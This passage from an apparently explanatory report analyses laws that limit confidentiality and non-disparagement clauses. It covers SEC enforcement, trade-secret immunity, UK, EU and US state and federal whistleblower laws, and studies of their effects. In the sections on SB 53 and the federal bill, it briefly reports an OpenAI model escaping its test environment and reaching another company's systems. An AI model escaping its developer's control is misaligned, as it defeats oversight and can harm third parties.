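The rule names only confidentiality agreements, but the SEC has also applied it to non-disparagement clauses. In *Recent Expansion of SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Enforcement*, the lawyers Aderton, Littman and Rubin (2024) describe the agency's 2016 case against NeuStar, whose severance agreements barred any communication with the SEC that "disparages, denigrates, maligns or impugns" the company. A report of fraud would almost inevitably do so. The SEC's order still allowed NeuStar to forbid the same remarks to other audiences.

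### Contracts that discourage reports without banning them

Companies began adding exceptions for reports to regulators, and the SEC then objected to terms that made those reports risky or unrewarding. AppFolio, a software company, had 68 consulting agreements that let contractors disclose information when the law required it. But contractors had to give the company written notice within two business days of receiving a government order, early enough for the company to contest the disclosure. The agreements therefore barred contractors from contacting an agency on their own initiative or answering one without alerting the company.

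Some agreements let people answer the SEC's questions but not approach it first. Nationwide Planning Associates, a brokerage, used such a term in agreements with clients it had compensated. The SEC found that clients would reasonably think they could not report anything unless an official asked. Under that term, someone with evidence of an undiscovered fraud could not report it, because the SEC would have no reason to question her.

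The largest penalty also involved clients. For more than three years, J.P. Morgan Securities asked customers who had received a credit or settlement above $1,000 to sign a release that required them to keep the payment, the facts behind it and everything about the account confidential. More than 300 signed. In January 2024 the company agreed to pay $18 million, although it had already changed the release to tell customers that they could speak to regulators. That is up to $60,000 per signature, far more than the SEC has usually demanded over employment contracts. Clients who have lost money are often the first to suspect a broker, which may help explain the penalty's size.

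A year later the SEC charged the investment firm Two Sigma over its agreement with departing employees. The agreement had a broad exception for reporting possible violations in good faith, but the firm also made employees state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. According to the National Law Review, the SEC decided that the exception did not make up for the required statement, because the exception protected future reports and the statement concerned past ones.

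Suppose an analyst had reported the firm to the SEC a month before she left. She would have had to lie in the agreement, reveal herself as a whistleblower, or refuse to sign and lose her severance pay. The carve-out wouldn't have helped her, because it did not exempt her from making the statement. Two Sigma paid $90 million, which also settled a separate charge that it had failed to fix known weaknesses in its investment models. CBRE, a property company that had required a similar statement, paid $375,000 in 2023. It had cooperated extensively, reviewing nearly 300 employment templates across more than 50 countries.

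The SEC also objects to agreements that make employees give up whistleblower awards. People whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. In September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven public companies whose agreements limited such awards. The penalties ranged from $19,500 to $1,386,000. At one of the companies, Acadia Healthcare, most of the agreements expressly allowed employees to take part in government whistleblower programmes but made them give up any payment.

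Foot Locker settled a similar charge in May 2026. Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees signed agreements that let them report to the SEC but waived any award for doing so. The company paid $148,000, or about $1,000 per person, without admitting the findings. Ervine (2026), in *SEC Enforcement*, notes that there was no sign that Foot Locker had tried to enforce the waiver or that the waiver had stopped anybody from reporting.

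Whether a waiver like Foot Locker's "impedes" a report is debatable. An employee who signs it may still speak, and she loses no money she already has. But Congress created the awards because whistleblowers risk their careers, and an employee who expects to become unemployable may not report a fraud without the prospect of an award. The SEC's reading fits the programme's purpose, though it interprets "impede" more broadly than in the KBR case.

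Aderton and colleagues advise companies not to rely on a general sentence saying that employees may do whatever the law permits. After several pages of prohibitions, such a sentence helps an employee only if she already knows the law. A sentence saying that she may contact the SEC without telling the company is much more useful to her.

### Whether the statute authorises the rule

The SEC wrote Rule 21F-17 under a statute that requires it to pay awards to whistleblowers, forbids employers to retaliate against them, and allows the SEC to make rules "necessary or appropriate" to carry out those provisions. The statute does not mention confidentiality agreements, so critics argue that the SEC has created an offence that Congress never approved. Their argument is strongest for agreements with customers, such as J.P. Morgan's, because the statute's ban on retaliation applies to employers.

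The SEC can reply that a reward for reporting is useless if companies can buy a promise not to report. A federal court in New York accepted the SEC's authority in *SEC v. Collector's Coffee*, which involved a memorabilia business that had made investors promise not to contact the agency. But that ruling came before *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had already rejected another of the SEC's whistleblower rules in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), because the rule protected people who didn't meet the statute's definition of a whistleblower.

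The statute's wording on implementing the programme probably covers a rule against silencing the people the programme is meant to reward. It gives less support for penalising each new kind of clause that discourages reporting. Companies usually settle, so courts have had little chance to decide. Those settlements don't show how a judge would have ruled, because a company may pay just to end the case.

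Enforcement also depends on who runs the SEC. It brought more than 20 cases between KBR's and September 2024. The law firm Debevoise, which Ervine quotes on Foot Locker, thinks the present Commission "may be less active" but will still pursue clauses that its staff consider clear violations. Employees can't collect the penalties or force the SEC to bring a case, so companies risk less by keeping old contracts in use when the Commission is less active.

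The rule covers only possible breaches of securities law, a tighter limit for people who worry about dangerous technology. An employee could tell the SEC that her company had misled investors about a failed safety test. But if the company had told investors nothing, the failure might be dangerous without being such a breach. In 2024 whistleblowers relied on the rule in a complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

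### Giving a trade secret to the government

An employee who reports a breach of the law may have to reveal a trade secret to explain it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act exempts people from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also lets them include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it out of the public record.

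Suppose the imaginary AI developer's cheaper training method, which it kept on restricted servers, uses hospital records that the company obtained illegally. An engineer could explain the whole method to a state prosecutor, including the parts a rival would pay for, but she could not post it online, even if that would get the hospital's attention faster. If the method were dangerous but broke no law, the immunity would not protect her at all.

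The Act requires employers to mention the immunity in contracts with employees, contractors and consultants that govern confidential information. An employer that leaves it out can still sue, but it cannot recover extra damages for wilful wrongdoing, or its legal fees, from a person it failed to notify. The penalty is mild, and an employee who never hears of the immunity may stay silent, in which case the employer has nobody to sue and loses nothing.

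A company can still sue an employee who claims the immunity. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade secret claim because it did not yet know what was in the documents or whether Loftus meant to use them only to report a violation. Employees may therefore have to prove their purpose after a company has sued them. The Act also does not excuse getting the information illegally, such as by breaking into a computer.

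The immunity is from liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law", but a confidentiality clause creates a separate liability in contract. A court could refuse to enforce the clause on public policy grounds, since it would be odd for an employee to owe contract damages for giving a prosecutor a secret when trade secret law protects her for doing so. She would have to persuade the court of this, whereas a law that voids the clause itself would make the argument unnecessary.

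### Section 43J in the United Kingdom

In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it claims to stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. The rest of the agreement stays in force. The section applies to confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses, in both employment contracts and settlements.

A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and danger to anybody's health or safety. The danger need not be illegal. For example, an employee in London with an unpublished test showing that her company's model recommends harmful doses of medicine could reveal it to her employer or a lawyer without identifying a law the company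 had broken.

She could also go to a regulator on an official list if she reasonably believed that the matter fell within its responsibilities and that her information was substantially true. The list also includes members of the House of Commons. Choosing a regulator could be difficult because Britain divides responsibility for AI among several. Medicines, personal data and online services have different regulators, and no regulator is specifically responsible for some risks of a general-purpose model.

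Unlike the SEC rule, the British Act sometimes protects a disclosure to a journalist. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or the regulator, reasonably expect retaliation if she tells them, or, if no listed regulator covers the subject, fear that her employer will destroy the evidence.

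A worker who reports an "exceptionally serious" failure does not need such a reason, but she must still meet the other conditions. A tribunal must consider whom she told, so she could more easily defend giving documents to a specialist reporter than posting them publicly online. The ban on personal gain would make it hard to rely on this protection for a paid memoir.

These tests allow a worker to go public, but she cannot be sure in advance that a tribunal will agree she has met them. They also protect only disclosures of information, not expressions of dissatisfaction. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal said a disclosure needs enough specific facts to be capable of showing wrongdoing or danger. A former employee who said only that her company's leaders were reckless would probably not meet that test, so section 43J would leave a ban on criticism in force against her.

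### California's law for frontier developers

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, an AI safety law that includes the first American whistleblower protections written for frontier AI companies. The protections have applied since January 2026. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the problem. The company breaks the law by signing such a contract, so the protection goes further than giving the employee a defence.

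The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large models reach. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring somebody. A tester who studies dangerous behaviour would qualify, but a salesperson who overheard that the company had ignored the tester's results probably would not.

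The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises this threshold as too high and compares it with federal laws that protect warnings about lesser dangers.

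SB 53 also lets covered employees report that the developer has broken the law's own transparency rules, which forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Their description of the law leaves this out. An employee who knew that her company had published a false account of its safeguards could report it without having to predict 50 casualties. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can use the California statute that the Google workers relied on, but it protects reports of legal violations, not reports of dangers that break no law. New York's general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

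SB 53 also requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and to send monthly updates to whoever made the report. This could help someone who wants a fault fixed without accusing anyone publicly. But the process relies on the company investigating itself, so the right to go to the Attorney General matters more when senior managers are the problem.

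Congress may replace parts of the law. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would set national rules for frontier developers. The office of its co-author Lori Trahan said the bill would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a section that would bar states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting.

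Those descriptions do not mention whistleblowers, so California's ban on gagging them might survive. But if the state's transparency rules lapsed, employees would lose the right to report breaches of them and would be protected only when reporting risks that met the catastrophic threshold. In November 2026 Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes.

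### The bill before Congress

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover present and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their job or the size of the model. They could report misconduct to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Justice Department, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone else in the company who they reasonably believed could deal with it.

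The bill protects employees who report either a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology or an "AI violation". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee is protected even if she is wrong about the facts, as long as her belief was reasonable.

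Sayidali and colleagues consider the bill's wording about danger its most important feature, because many of the most serious AI risks are not yet illegal. They use the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, since most American whistleblower laws for private companies concern particular kinds of lawbreaking.

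The bill would improve her position, but she would have to believe both that the danger existed and that the company had failed to respond appropriately. If managers were already strengthening the test environment when she made her report, they could argue that the company was responding appropriately. She could answer that a reasonable person could think the repairs inadequate. She might also be able to call the weakness a security lapse, but only if it could have let somebody acquire the technology, which is different from letting a model attack someone else.

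An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The ban on forced arbitration matters because arbitration kept a judge from ruling on whether Sarah Wynn-Williams's clause was valid.

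However, the bill targets retaliation more than contracts. It forbids an employer to punish or threaten somebody "because of any lawful act" she has done in making a report, but it doesn't forbid the employer to write a frightening clause. If she reads the clause and stays silent, she has done nothing the employer could retaliate for, so she has no claim. Rule 21F-17 lets the SEC act against the clause even then, and SB 53 makes it unlawful to enter into the contract.

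Grassley has said that gag clauses are a reason for the bill. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office complained that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. A provision that expressly voided such agreements would address this complaint more directly than a right to claim lost pay. Twenty-two organisations have written in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it.

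The original bill did not become law through committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with extending protection to them. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering the defence bill, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

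In late September, Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). That month, Grassley's office listed the defence bill among Congress's unfinished business, and at the start of December legislators were still negotiating what to attach to it.

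As of early December 2026, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has not passed, so it protects nobody. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has had support from both parties, so it may survive the change, but it will face new committee leaders and compete with many other AI proposals.

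### The EU directive and the AI Act

The European Union adopted a general whistleblower directive in 2019, which member states put into effect through their own laws. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The directive protects a wider group than the American laws do. Contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants can qualify, as well as current and former workers.

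Whistleblowers may report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. For the most capable general-purpose models, that authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which opened a reporting channel in November 2025. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and they can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is very likely to happen. For example, an employee could report that her company had released one of these models without the proper assessment of systemic risks that the AI Act requires.

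Under this requirement, a company must look for certain dangers and reduce them, so an employee may be able to report a danger even if no specific rule forbids it. In the Hugging Face example, if the AI Act applied to the model, an employee could report that OpenAI had neglected a risk it was legally required to manage. A danger outside the Act's duties would be reportable only if it fell under another area of EU law that the directive covers.

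Under the directive, someone who makes a protected report has not broken any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She can rely on this against a claim for breach of confidentiality, trade secret violation or defamation. Employers may not use a contract, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, to waive her rights.

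It also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee can normally go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit, which is usually three months. She does not have to wait if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or be unlikely to succeed. A three-month wait is tolerable for a defective record-keeping system, but an AI company might release several versions of a model in that time. The exception for imminent danger is therefore important in AI, though an employee would have to guess how courts would apply it to a risk they had never considered.

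### Why newspapers are seldom on the list

Employees have good reason to take secrets to officials before making them public. A prosecutor can study a training method without giving it to the company's rivals, and can demand more documents if the employee has seen only some of the evidence. An employee who publishes the method cannot make it secret again, even if she turns out to have misunderstood it. A law that protects confidential reports can therefore help uncover wrongdoing while preserving most of the value of a legitimate secret.

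This reasoning hardly applies to non-disparagement clauses. If the imaginary researcher says that the safety team is too small, and relies only on published papers, she reveals no secret for an official to protect. Letting her speak only to an official would just keep her opinion from the customers, colleagues and voters who might have used it. Yet under these American laws, she could give a prosecutor the company's most valuable trade secret as evidence of a crime and still owe damages for telling a newspaper that the safety team is too small.

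Reports to officials also help only if the officials have the power to act. A regulator with no power over a dangerous but lawful model can take no action on a warning, and the employee's contract may still stop her from telling anyone else that the regulator did nothing.

An employee can reach the public indirectly through Congress, because its members can hold open hearings. Wynn-Williams did this, although the arbitrator had suggested that she could not talk to legislators informally. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an employee who informally told any member of Congress about an AI danger, and the member could then raise it in public. But the employee would depend on the member's interest and could not correct the story herself if the member got it wrong.

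The Whistleblower Protection Act gives US federal employees broader protection. It covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if they are not made to an official, unless a statute or a secrecy order specifically forbids the disclosure. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to remove marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. The government dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Act could protect him, because only an agency regulation, not a statute, had specifically prohibited the disclosure.

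## Limits on silence about harassment, and what followed them

Whistleblower laws mostly protect an employee because of whom she tells, but other laws protect her for speaking about particular subjects, such as harassment. She may describe harassment to a journalist, a friend or a job applicant, and her employer cannot enforce a promise of silence. Legislators passed most of these laws after October 2017, when the #MeToo movement exposed how often settlements had hidden sexual misconduct.

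That month Zelda Perkins, a former assistant to the film producer Harvey Weinstein, broke one of those settlements by talking to the *Financial Times*. She had promised nineteen years earlier, in an agreement worth £250,000, not to reveal that he had harassed her. According to Hoffman and Lampmann, her breach prompted many other victims to tell their stories. A law that protected only reports to officials would not have protected her, because she spoke to a newspaper.

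By August 2024, at least sixteen US states had restricted such agreements, according to the Stanford Law School policy brief *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026). The table compares the federal law and four state laws with a British law that has not yet taken effect.

| Law | What the employee may talk about | Which promises it affects | Does it reach non-disparagement clauses? | What can stay secret |
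|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak Out Act, United States | Sexual assault and sexual harassment | Those made before the dispute arose | Yes, by name | Trade secrets and proprietary information |
| SB 820, California | The facts of a filed claim of sexual assault, harassment or discrimination | Settlements | Yes, if the clause prevents her from disclosing those facts | The sum paid, the claimant's identity if she asks, and unrelated business secrets |
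| SB 331, California | Any unlawful act in the workplace | Mainly severance agreements | Yes, by name | Trade secrets, the sum paid, and confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts |
| New Jersey's 2019 statute | Details of a claim of discrimination, retaliation or harassment | Employment contracts and settlements | Yes, since a 2024 ruling | Trade secrets, business plans and customer information |
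| Silenced No More Act, Washington | Illegal discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations, sexual assault, and conduct against a clear public policy | Almost any agreement between employer and employee | Yes, by name | Trade secrets, the sum paid, and confidential information that does not involve illegal acts |
| Section 202A, United Kingdom (not in force) | Harassment, discrimination and the employer's response | Employment contracts and settlements, with exceptions | Yes, if the clause prevents her from speaking about them | Commercially sensitive information |

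*Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the states that restrict these agreements still let employers protect trade secrets. This does little harm to victims, because the way a manager treated his assistant is rarely a trade secret. "Proprietary information", which the federal law also exempts, is vaguer, and an employer might try to apply it to the file on a harassment complaint. California and Washington make that argument harder, since they exempt other confidential information only if it does not involve unlawful acts.

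### Promises made before a dispute

The U.S. Congress's *Speak Out Act* (2022) applies nationwide but leaves many promises of silence in force. In a dispute over sexual assault or sexual harassment, courts may not enforce a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause that the employee agreed to "before the dispute arises", if someone alleges unlawful conduct. Congress defined a non-disparagement clause as a promise not to make a "negative statement" about another party that relates to the contract, claim or case. This definition covers true statements as well as false ones.

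A new employee who promises silence cannot know that a manager will later harass her, so she cannot judge what the promise is worth. When she settles a complaint, she knows what happened and can ask a lawyer whether the money is enough. The Act therefore leaves settlements like Perkins's in force. It would do the same for Sarah Wynn-Williams's severance agreement with Facebook if she had already accused Joel Kaplan of harassment when she signed it.

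JD Supra's *Silenced No More*, a legal commentary, points out that the Act does not define "dispute". CHRO Association's *Congress Passes Law Limiting NDAs*, written for heads of human resources, says that courts will have to decide whether a dispute begins with the harassment or with the complaint. Suppose a manager harasses an employee in March. In April she signs a new contract with a non-disparagement clause to get a promotion, and in June she complains. If the dispute began in June, no court may enforce the clause against her account of the harassment, but if it began in March, the Act does not help her. The June reading fits the rule's purpose better, because she was not settling anything when she signed in April.

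The Act applies to claims filed after it became law on 7 December 2022. Yet Congress recorded in the Act that an estimated 87% to 94% of people who experience sexual harassment never file a formal complaint. An employee who wants to warn her colleagues without filing a claim cannot be sure the Act protects her.

Employers may also keep putting these clauses in contracts, since the Act stops courts from enforcing them but sets no penalty for writing them. However, the Act leaves stronger state laws in place, and several states had already passed such laws before Congress acted.

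### States that also limit settlements

California passed two laws in 2018 that took effect in January 2019. Under SB 1300, an employer may not make a job, continued employment, a raise or a bonus conditional on signing a non-disparagement agreement, or any other document, that denies the worker the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace.

SB 820, also called the STAND Act, bans settlement terms that prevent an employee from disclosing factual information about a claim of sexual harassment, sexual assault or discrimination, but only if she has filed the claim in court or with a government agency. It would not free a woman in Perkins's position to speak if she settled before filing.

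SB 331 broadened both laws from January 2022. It expanded the rule on settlements from sex discrimination to other kinds of discrimination, such as racial discrimination, and applied the ban on hiding unlawful acts to severance agreements. If a non-disparagement clause in a severance agreement restricts talk about working conditions, the employer must add a sentence telling the employee that she may discuss conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. This addresses the chilling effect more directly than the Speak Out Act does, because she learns of her right from the same agreement that might otherwise have deterred her from speaking.

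In California, an employer can still buy an employee's silence about harassment by settling before she files a claim outside the company. SB 331 exempts settlements she negotiates after complaining internally, and SB 820 does not apply until she files.

Washington's Silenced No More Act, in force since June 2022, bars employers from asking an employee to promise silence about conduct she reasonably believed was illegal. It applies to employment contracts, severance agreements and settlements, whether or not she has filed a claim. An employer that asks for such a promise owes her $10,000 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus her legal fees. The law also lets her discuss conduct that is "against a clear mandate of public policy", which might include hiding a hazard in breach of safety rules, even if nobody had harassed her. But she would have to show that the public policy was clear,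 which would be difficult for a new technology with few rules.

### *Savage v. Township of Neptune*

New Jersey's 2019 statute makes a provision in an employment contract or settlement unenforceable against an employee if it has "the purpose or effect of concealing the details" of a claim of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. A confidentiality clause plainly can do that. The statute does not mention non-disparagement clauses, and an employer could argue that such a clause conceals nothing, because the employee may still state the facts as long as she does not make the employer look bad.

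The New Jersey Supreme Court considered the question in the case of Christine Savage, a former police sergeant in Neptune Township. She sued her department in December 2013 and settled, then sued again in 2016, alleging continued sex discrimination and retaliation. In July 2020 she settled the second case and accepted a clause that barred both sides from disparaging each other's past behaviour. The next month she told NBC New York that the department was still a "good old boys club", and the township asked a court to enforce the agreement.

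A state appeals court ruled that the clause was valid but that Savage had not broken it, because she had criticised the department's present behaviour rather than its past. That reasoning would not have protected an employee who described what her managers had done before she settled.

In May 2024 the New Jersey Supreme Court read the statute more broadly and refused to enforce the clause. According to the National Law Review, the judges decided that the statute applies whether a contract calls a provision "non-disclosure" or "non-disparagement". News From The States' *N.J. high court sides with former cop in town's disparagement claim* quotes Chief Justice Stuart Rabner, who wrote that survivors have a right to tell their story "that cannot be taken away from them by a settlement agreement".

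The court's approach makes sense because any honest account of discrimination will make the people responsible look bad. But the ruling leaves many non-disparagement clauses in force. The statute protects details relating to a claim of discrimination, retaliation or harassment, so a New Jersey employer may still pay a departing employee not to criticise its products or finances.

Laws with narrower wording might not protect a remark like Savage's. "Good old boys club" doesn't identify a person or describe an incident, so it is closer to an opinion than to a fact. California's SB 820 protects "factual information" about a claim, and an employer there could argue that the law doesn't cover such a remark.

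### The British ban that has not started

Britain has passed a similar law but has not brought it into force. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will add section 202A to the 1996 Act, which already protects whistleblowers from gag clauses under section 43J. Ministers explained in an April 2026 statement, UK Government's *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), that the new section will void any provision in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it stops the worker from speaking out about relevant harassment or discrimination. It will also protect what she says about her employer's response. A worker could then tell a newspaper that her company had ignored her complaint, even if her contract banned criticism.

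The UK Government's *Non disclosure agreements factsheet* says that employers will still be able to protect commercially sensitive information and intellectual property. It also says that the government will announce a start date after a public consultation, which closed on 8 July 2026. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* gives September 2027 as the start date. The new section will not apply to agreements signed before it starts, so a promise of silence in an earlier settlement can stay in force permanently.

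Since 6 April 2026 the whistleblowing law has expressly listed sexual harassment among the subjects of a protected disclosure, according to CMS's *Discrimination and harassment changes*, a law firm's guide. Section 43J therefore voids a clause that stops a worker from reporting sexual harassment to her employer or a suitable regulator. She still has to meet the strict conditions described earlier before she can safely tell a newspaper, though section 202A would remove them.

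### Victims who want confidentiality

Some victims want a settlement to stay private. Debra Katz, a lawyer whom Hoffman and Lampmann quote, argues that people who cannot resolve a complaint privately are "not going to come forward". Other critics of the limits worry that victims will get less money. One critic quoted in the Stanford Law School brief predicted that harassers would "never make payments to victims without getting silence in return".

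A victim who wants privacy can usually keep quiet without a contract, but she needs her employer's promise not to identify her. Her own promise of silence mainly benefits the employer, although she may get more money for it. Under California's SB 820, she can ask for her identity to stay confidential, and either side can insist on keeping the settlement amount secret, but the employer cannot make her hide what happened. She can also decide years later to speak publicly.

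In New Jersey, if an employee accuses her employer and reveals enough for people to identify it, the employer's own promise of silence becomes unenforceable too, so it can answer her.

New York allows a settlement to hide the facts if confidentiality is the "complainant's preference", and gives the complainant 21 days to consider the term. Hoffman and Lampmann think this rule forbids only agreements that the parties never really made. The Stanford brief calls such laws "phantom reforms" because employers will press victims to prefer confidentiality, and it groups New York's law with those of Illinois, Maine, New Mexico and Utah.

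The waiting period gives a victim time to get advice. But if an employer offers $100,000 with silence and nothing without it, her signature shows only that she preferred $100,000 to nothing. An employer could test whether she wants the clause by offering the same sum with or without it. It would seldom want to, because it would get nothing for its money if she chose to speak.

Britain plans a version of New York's approach with more safeguards. Section 202A will not apply to "excepted agreements", which the government still has to define. JD Supra's *UK government consults on new NDA restrictions* reports a proposal that the worker should first receive independent written advice. DLA Piper's *Employment Rights Act* adds that she would have to consent in writing, with full information, and would get a cooling-off period. She could still tell certain people, such as lawyers, regulators, union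 representatives and support services. These conditions would help a worker understand the bargain, but future colleagues would still not learn about the harasser. Anyone who judges such contracts by the harm to outsiders, as Hoffman and Lampmann do, will find these safeguards inadequate.

The predictions about money and lawsuits are easier to test. A team led by David Freeman Engstrom, Nora Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach examined more than 250,000 cases filed in Los Angeles County Superior Court before and after SB 820 took effect. The Stanford brief, from the centre the Engstroms direct, reports only a modest drop in filings and a slight rise in cases lasting more than 18 months. The number of recorded steps per case fell slightly, so lawyers do not seem to have fought harder under the new law.

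The researchers also interviewed nearly two dozen lawyers. Only one thought the law had weakened victims' bargaining position, and that lawyer estimated that this happened in about 10% of cases. The others agreed settlements had not shrunk. Some interviewees said victims were relieved that they no longer had to fear a lawsuit or a secret arbitration.

The court records are good evidence against the prediction that litigation would increase sharply or nearly stop. The evidence on settlement amounts is weaker because they are private, so it depends on what lawyers remember and choose to report. The records also leave out disputes settled before filing, a stage at which California still allowed employers to buy silence. If employers responded by settling earlier, the study could have missed much of the law's effect.

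According to the brief, this is because SB 820 lets both sides hide what they most want to hide, the settlement amount and the victim's name. Employers often fear that publishing a large settlement will attract similar demands, and victims often fear publicity. If that is right, the results may not hold for a law that forced the parties to disclose either one.

### What employees wrote after the laws changed

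These laws also let economists test whether gag clauses hide information from job-seekers. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, to study what happened after California (through SB 1300), New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct. Illinois counts here despite its weak rule on settlements because, since January 2020, it has also voided terms that employers impose as a condition of a job if they prevent truthful statements about unlawful employment practices.

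An early draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), compares the change in reviews in the three states with the change elsewhere over the same period. It then checks whether the difference was larger in industries where more workers have signed NDAs. About 70% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services have signed one, compared with 41% in construction.

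Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings in California fell by 0.30 stars in professional services and by 0.15 in construction, while both fell by 0.10 in states with no new law. Subtracting the fall elsewhere leaves 0.20 for professional services and 0.05 for construction. The remaining gap is 0.15 stars:

(0.30 − 0.10) − (0.15 − 0.10) = 0.15

This calculation would cancel out the effect of an event that lowered ratings equally across California, such as a rise in rents, but not the effect of one that mainly upset office workers there.

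The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary from Sojourner's employer, gives the published results. Average ratings fell by about 6%, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the "Cons" section, which covers a job's disadvantages, and no more or less in the "Pros" section.

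The authors think ratings fell because employees were reporting problems they had previously kept quiet about. Workplaces could instead have got worse, but a law that makes misconduct harder to hide gives employers no reason to treat people worse. Two other results support the authors' explanation. The fall was concentrated among companies that already had low ratings, and reviewers became less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title. The 2022 draft also reports a rise in complaints to the federal agencies for discrimination and workplace safety.

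After the new laws, employers' ratings within the same labour market spread further apart, so good employers became easier to recognise. This fits the earlier example of the job-seeker who hears only praise.

It is harder to say which part of the laws made the difference, because the three states also strengthened protection against retaliation, according to an abstract of the 2022 study. Some employees may have started to speak because they were less afraid of a lawsuit over their contracts, and others, who had signed nothing, because they were less afraid of losing their jobs. Reviews by former employees would come closer to isolating the effect of the limits on contracts, since a company cannot dismiss someone who has already left, though it can still give her a bad reference.

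Sockin and colleagues estimated in 2022 that news coverage of NDAs accounted for 20% to 30% of the effects on ratings and on whether reviewers hid details about themselves. They also found similar but temporary effects after the Weinstein scandal, more than a year before the laws. Some employees may have reacted to the news without knowing that their contracts had changed.

The study also cannot compare confidentiality clauses with non-disparagement clauses. It uses "broad NDA" for both, because employers often put them in the same document. A review that reads "my manager shouted at us every morning" could break either clause. The results therefore support the claim that gag clauses distort what outsiders believe, but do not show that bans on criticism do more of the damage.

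### Business news, working conditions and hiring

Employees may also take their complaints to reporters. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) mentions an Amazon employee who instead described discrimination on Reddit in 2017. The employee chose an anonymous website because they expected Amazon to fire anyone who broke an NDA by talking to the media.

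The researchers compared the number of press articles between 2018 and 2021 about companies headquartered in the same three states with the number about companies based elsewhere. Coverage rose after the new laws, especially coverage of legal issues and corporate social responsibility. The increase came from negative articles about companies with many employees, and share prices reacted more strongly to those articles than before. Articles on legal issues also cited employees or anonymous sources more often.

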